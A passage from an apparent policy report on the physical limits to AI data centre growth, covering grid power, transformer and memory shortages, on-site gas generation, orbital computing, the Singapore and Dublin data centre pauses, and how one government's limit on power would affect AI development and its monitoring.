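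The IEA estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, puts the wait for transformers at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom.

A developer can order transformers while the grid operator studies its application, so the slowest of these steps sets the opening date. New applicants face the longest waits, while most sites opening now joined the queue years ago or found a way around it. At the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching a gigawatt of power took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

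Memory is scarce because AI chips need so much of it. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

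Higher prices have so far produced little extra memory. In the third quarter of 2026, makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, earned almost five times as much as a year earlier but sold only about 4% more DRAM, according to the Vietnamese news report *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã* (Kiến Thức). A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and some large ones will add little supply before 2027 or 2028. The manufacturer SK Hynix has warned that the shortage may last until 2030 (cited in Forss, 2026, *The AI infrastructure paradox*).

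Chip packaging also limited AI in 2025, and the IEA's November *World Energy Outlook* still lists it as a shortage, along with memory and power equipment. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency expects all three shortages to persist in the coming years.

Developers also face local opposition and rising debts. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion that stalled or fell behind in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kiến Thức. Spencer and Singh expect the largest technology companies to invest almost all the cash they generate this year, so these companies increasingly have to borrow.

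### Which shortage comes first, and for whom

In the United States, power is probably a tighter limit than memory at the moment. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because power equipment is in short supply. As mentioned earlier, the memory supply can support about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide. If between half and three-quarters of them go to the United States, which is roughly its share of existing capacity, American sites would need room for 12 to 18 gigawatts. The two figures count slightly different things, but they suggest that the country is running short of data centres with power before it runs short of memory.

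The gap isn't large, however. If American developers solved their power problems tomorrow, they could perhaps open sites two or three times as fast before they ran short of memory.

Whether the power supply limits a company also depends on its size. Large buyers have reserved their chips in advance. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027. These buyers mainly need places with enough power to run the chips. The same article reports Sam Altman's warning that chipmakers are overlooking the limits on how fast new data centres can open. Smaller companies without long contracts have to pay the market price for memory, if they can get it at all.

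China, by contrast, is short of efficient chips rather than power. It connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by Delaware Valley Journal. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre, without the computers, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But US export controls keep the most efficient chips out, and the Huawei systems that replace them use much more power.

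China has enough electricity to make up for this inefficiency. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, matching the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would take about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or nearly 3 gigawatts with cooling. Most of the capacity China added in 2024 was wind and solar, which produce much less than their rated power on average. Even if the new plants average only a fifth of their rated power, they supply 86 gigawatts, and such a site would use about 3% of that. A limit on chips therefore restrains Chinese developers far more than a shortage of power does.

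Europe is short of grid capacity and has fewer alternatives to the grid. Forss reports that applications to connect to the British grid have risen from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and that planned data centres in Denmark and Finland would need far more power than either country's current peak demand. Natural gas is also expensive. Spencer and Singh calculate that a European data centre with its own gas plant would pay $190 to $300 per MWh for power as reliable as the grid's, while industrial customers in the EU pay about $150 on average.

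In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business scholar in Dublin, describes the power shortage as a set of local bottlenecks where data center campuses grow faster than the grid. The shortage doesn't mean that the world lacks electricity. This distinction matters for policy because a developer can escape a local bottleneck by moving.

### Why a shortage matters more than the price

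Suppose a 1-gigawatt site runs at full power all year and pays $60 per MWh for electricity, or $526 million in total. If the site cost $32 billion to build and equip, spreading that over five years adds $6.4 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost from about $6.9 billion to $7.5 billion, or by 8%.

The construction cost is realistic. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power, or $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware. Two more detailed estimates give the electricity bill a similar or somewhat larger share:

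| Estimate | Electricity per year | Other costs per year | Rise in total cost if electricity doubles in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $0.53 billion | $6.4 billion | 8% |
| Epoch AI | $0.59 billion | $7.9 billion | 7% |
| Foxconn | $1.3 billion | $7.8 billion | 14% |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's cost model of a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power. The model assumes an electricity price of $83 per MWh, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%. Its other costs are higher than in the example partly because they include a return for investors. The last row is for NVIDIA's newest hardware, and its other costs include only depreciation. It comes from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A site that drew a steady gigawatt would have to pay almost $150 per MWh for its electricity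 bill to match Foxconn's figure, so 14% is probably too high for most of the United States.

A data center's owner loses far more money by going without electricity than by paying a high price for it. If the $32 billion site stood finished but unpowered for a year, its owner would lose $6.4 billion of the equipment's useful life. Power from an on-site gas plant might cost $200 per MWh instead of $60, which adds about $1.2 billion a year. Five years of that premium would still cost less than one idle year. Developers try to have the chips delivered when the building is ready, so a delay mostly means losing revenue and falling behind competitors. Even so, they have a strong reason to pay almost any price for early power.

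A tax on electricity would therefore do little to slow AI. A government would have to raise the price of electricity from $60 to about $455 per MWh to increase the example site's total cost by half. Refusing to supply the power would stop the site no matter how much the developer was willing to pay, unless the developer could get the power elsewhere.

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Electricity is a small share of total costs, so developers can afford expensive alternatives to the grid. How much these alternatives help depends on whether developers can get them soon enough.

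### Generating power on site

The most popular alternative is to burn gas next to the data centre. When xAI opened its first Memphis site in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The company used fewer turbines once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection and large batteries.

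Many developers want to copy this, but few had started building when Spencer and Singh published their report in April 2026. They count about 5.6 gigawatts of on-site gas plants under construction, nearly all in the United States, more than 70 in development and another 21 proposed. Satellite images of 63 planned plants with a combined 50 gigawatts show how slowly the projects were moving:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
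|---|---|---|
| No work on site | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare turbines, because a turbine is out of service for 5–15% of the year. Spencer and Singh calculate that 1 gigawatt of reliable power requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Because the wait for new turbines is five years, they doubt that on-site generation is generally faster than waiting for the grid. They expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site generation worldwide by 2030, which would cover 6–13% of the growth in US data centre capacity.

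SemiAnalysis expects far more on-site generation. In June 2026, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecast that more than half of the data centres opening each year in the United States would generate their own power by 2028. By September, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site equipment (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). Allowing for spare units, that equipment could supply data centres drawing 44 to 58 gigawatts.

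These orders are stronger evidence than proposals and more recent than the satellite survey, so the IEA's range is probably too low. But manufacturers still have to fill the orders, and the leading turbine makers can produce only 50 to 60 gigawatts a year for all their customers, most of whom don't run data centres. Developers can also use piston engines and fuel cells, which other manufacturers make.

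On-site plants also need batteries. Spencer and Singh describe an AI training block whose load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical fast-starting turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output. They expect the capacity of large batteries at data centres, excluding ordinary backup units, to grow from 5 gigawatts today to 20–25 gigawatts by 2030. These batteries would also make training harder to recognise from outside, as the previous section explained.

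A developer that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but officials can still refuse the plant's air permit, gas pipeline or site. A limit that covered only grid connections would leave a large gap, because developers could generate their own power. The Sanders bill would close that gap by applying to the whole site.

### Using the grid when it has room

A cheaper alternative is to use less power when demand peaks. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, which leaves much of their equipment usually idle. Works in Progress reports that 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused for half the time in 2024. A data center operator that agrees to cut its load at peak times can often connect before the utility has finished new lines. If it switched off completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose just over 1% of its computing time,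 and running on batteries during those hours could reduce that loss.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants and storage as well as data centres, were waiting in connection queues worldwide in early 2026. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. Many of these projects will never go ahead, so the estimate mainly shows how much of the present shortage comes from connection rules, which regulators could relax much faster than utilities could build lines.

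Developers could also spread a training run over several places with spare power. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A strict limit on the size of each site might lead them to spread runs across sites first instead.

### Building abroad or in orbit

Several governments are eager to host the data centres that others turn away. Developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts of capacity in the Middle East and more than 6 in Southeast Asia, according to Spencer and Singh. Most of the Middle Eastern projects are in the very early stages, and in 2026 the war with Iran made data centres in the region military targets. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably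 wouldn't derail the growth of computing.

When developers move their data centres elsewhere, the queue for grid power moves too. When the Canadian province of Alberta invited data centres, developers asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts.

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where they would not need a power grid. Google is exploring a solar-powered one, and in November 2025 it announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight there carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it into electricity would need to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt.

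The heat is harder to remove than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate it:

P = 2εσAT<sup>4</sup>

Here P is the heat radiated per second, A is the area of a flat radiator that faces open space on both sides, and T is its temperature in kelvins. The emissivity ε is about 0.9 for a good radiator, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 60 °C, a square metre radiates about 1,250 watts, so a gigawatt needs about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, and more if sunlight falls on it. The International Space Station's panels generate at most about a quarter of a megawatt. Companies would have to launch thousands of times as much equipment as the station has to replace one large campus, so orbital computing is unlikely to relieve the power shortage in the next few years.

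A large AI system would also be hard to hide in orbit, because a company needs a government's permission to launch and other states can track large satellites from the ground. But inspectors couldn't visit the satellites, and nobody could cut their power from outside.

### The pauses in Singapore and Dublin

Two earlier restrictions give some idea of what happens when one government limits data centres. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 but has since allowed only small amounts of new capacity. Its latest call for applications offers 200 megawatts, according to Spencer and Singh.

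Much of the building went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Epoch AI ranks the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru fifth among the AI data centres it tracks, with 473 megawatts of IT power, and lists a second DayOne site nearby. The Nusajaya campus alone has more than twice the capacity that Singapore is now offering to all applicants combined.

Singapore's pause on new data centres was probably not the only reason for the growth in Johor. Johor has more land, and Malaysia offers incentives to data centre developers. Most of the growth also came after the AI boom began in late 2022, when the full pause had already ended. Singapore as a whole uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average, so a campus the size of Nusajaya would have been difficult to fit there under any policy. Still, the pause gave developers who wanted to serve Singapore a good reason to build in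 Johor, within sight of it.

Ireland's restriction began with its grid company, EirGrid, rather than a ministry. From about 2022, EirGrid in effect stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin, and it expected the pause to last until 2028. Data centres' electricity consumption kept growing because the pause applied only to new contracts, and sites that already had contracts kept adding servers. Data centres used 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

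It is less clear where the rejected Dublin projects went, because no single neighbour absorbed them as Johor absorbed Singapore's. Amazon paused further investment in Ireland. Spencer and Singh find that Europe's planned data centres are more spread out than those in any other established market, and the plans for Denmark and Finland are very large. That would fit a move away from Dublin, but the Nordic countries also attract developers with cheap, low-carbon power and cool air, so those plans may have little to do with Dublin.

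Some developers around Dublin planned to generate their own electricity from gas. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy requiring new data centres to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. The country has gone from refusing connections to accepting data centres that bring their own power, much as PJM wanted to do in the United States.

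### What a limit by one government would do

Singapore and Ireland are small, so AI developers could easily replace the data centre capacity those countries refused. A national limit in the United States, which has about half the world's data centre capacity, would be much harder to escape. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The projects proposed in the Middle East and Southeast Asia would provide about 16 gigawatts, a third of that, even if developers completed all of them by then. Europe also has long queues for grid connections. A strict American limit would therefore slow AI for several years and move part of its growth abroad.

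China would be the main exception. It has enough electricity for far more computing, but American companies could not move their chips there under current export controls. Chinese developers would keep growing at the rate their own chip supply allows. An American limit would therefore reduce the United States' lead, and this is the main reason the federal government is trying to speed up grid connections instead.

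Governments cannot rely on the present power shortage to limit AI, and a government that wanted a lasting limit would have to impose one. Despite the waits, the capacity of the purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks rose about tenfold in two years. Spencer and Singh expect the physical constraints to ease after 2030, as manufacturers build new factories and regulators clear the queues.

A limit on power could also make AI harder to observe, though more in some cases than in others. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the electricity company's records, but the government can require a meter on its turbines before granting a permit. Splitting a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites would still leave each using more than 800 megawatts. A developer would need about a thousand sites to get each one below roughly 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite searches begin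 to fail.

A regulator loses more when data centres move abroad. Singapore's officials could have required any new data centre to report its electricity use, but they have no such power over a campus in Johor Bahru. A government that limits data centres at home would be able to monitor more AI activity if it first agreed with the likely host countries to share meter readings, or made access to its chips depend on reporting electricity use.
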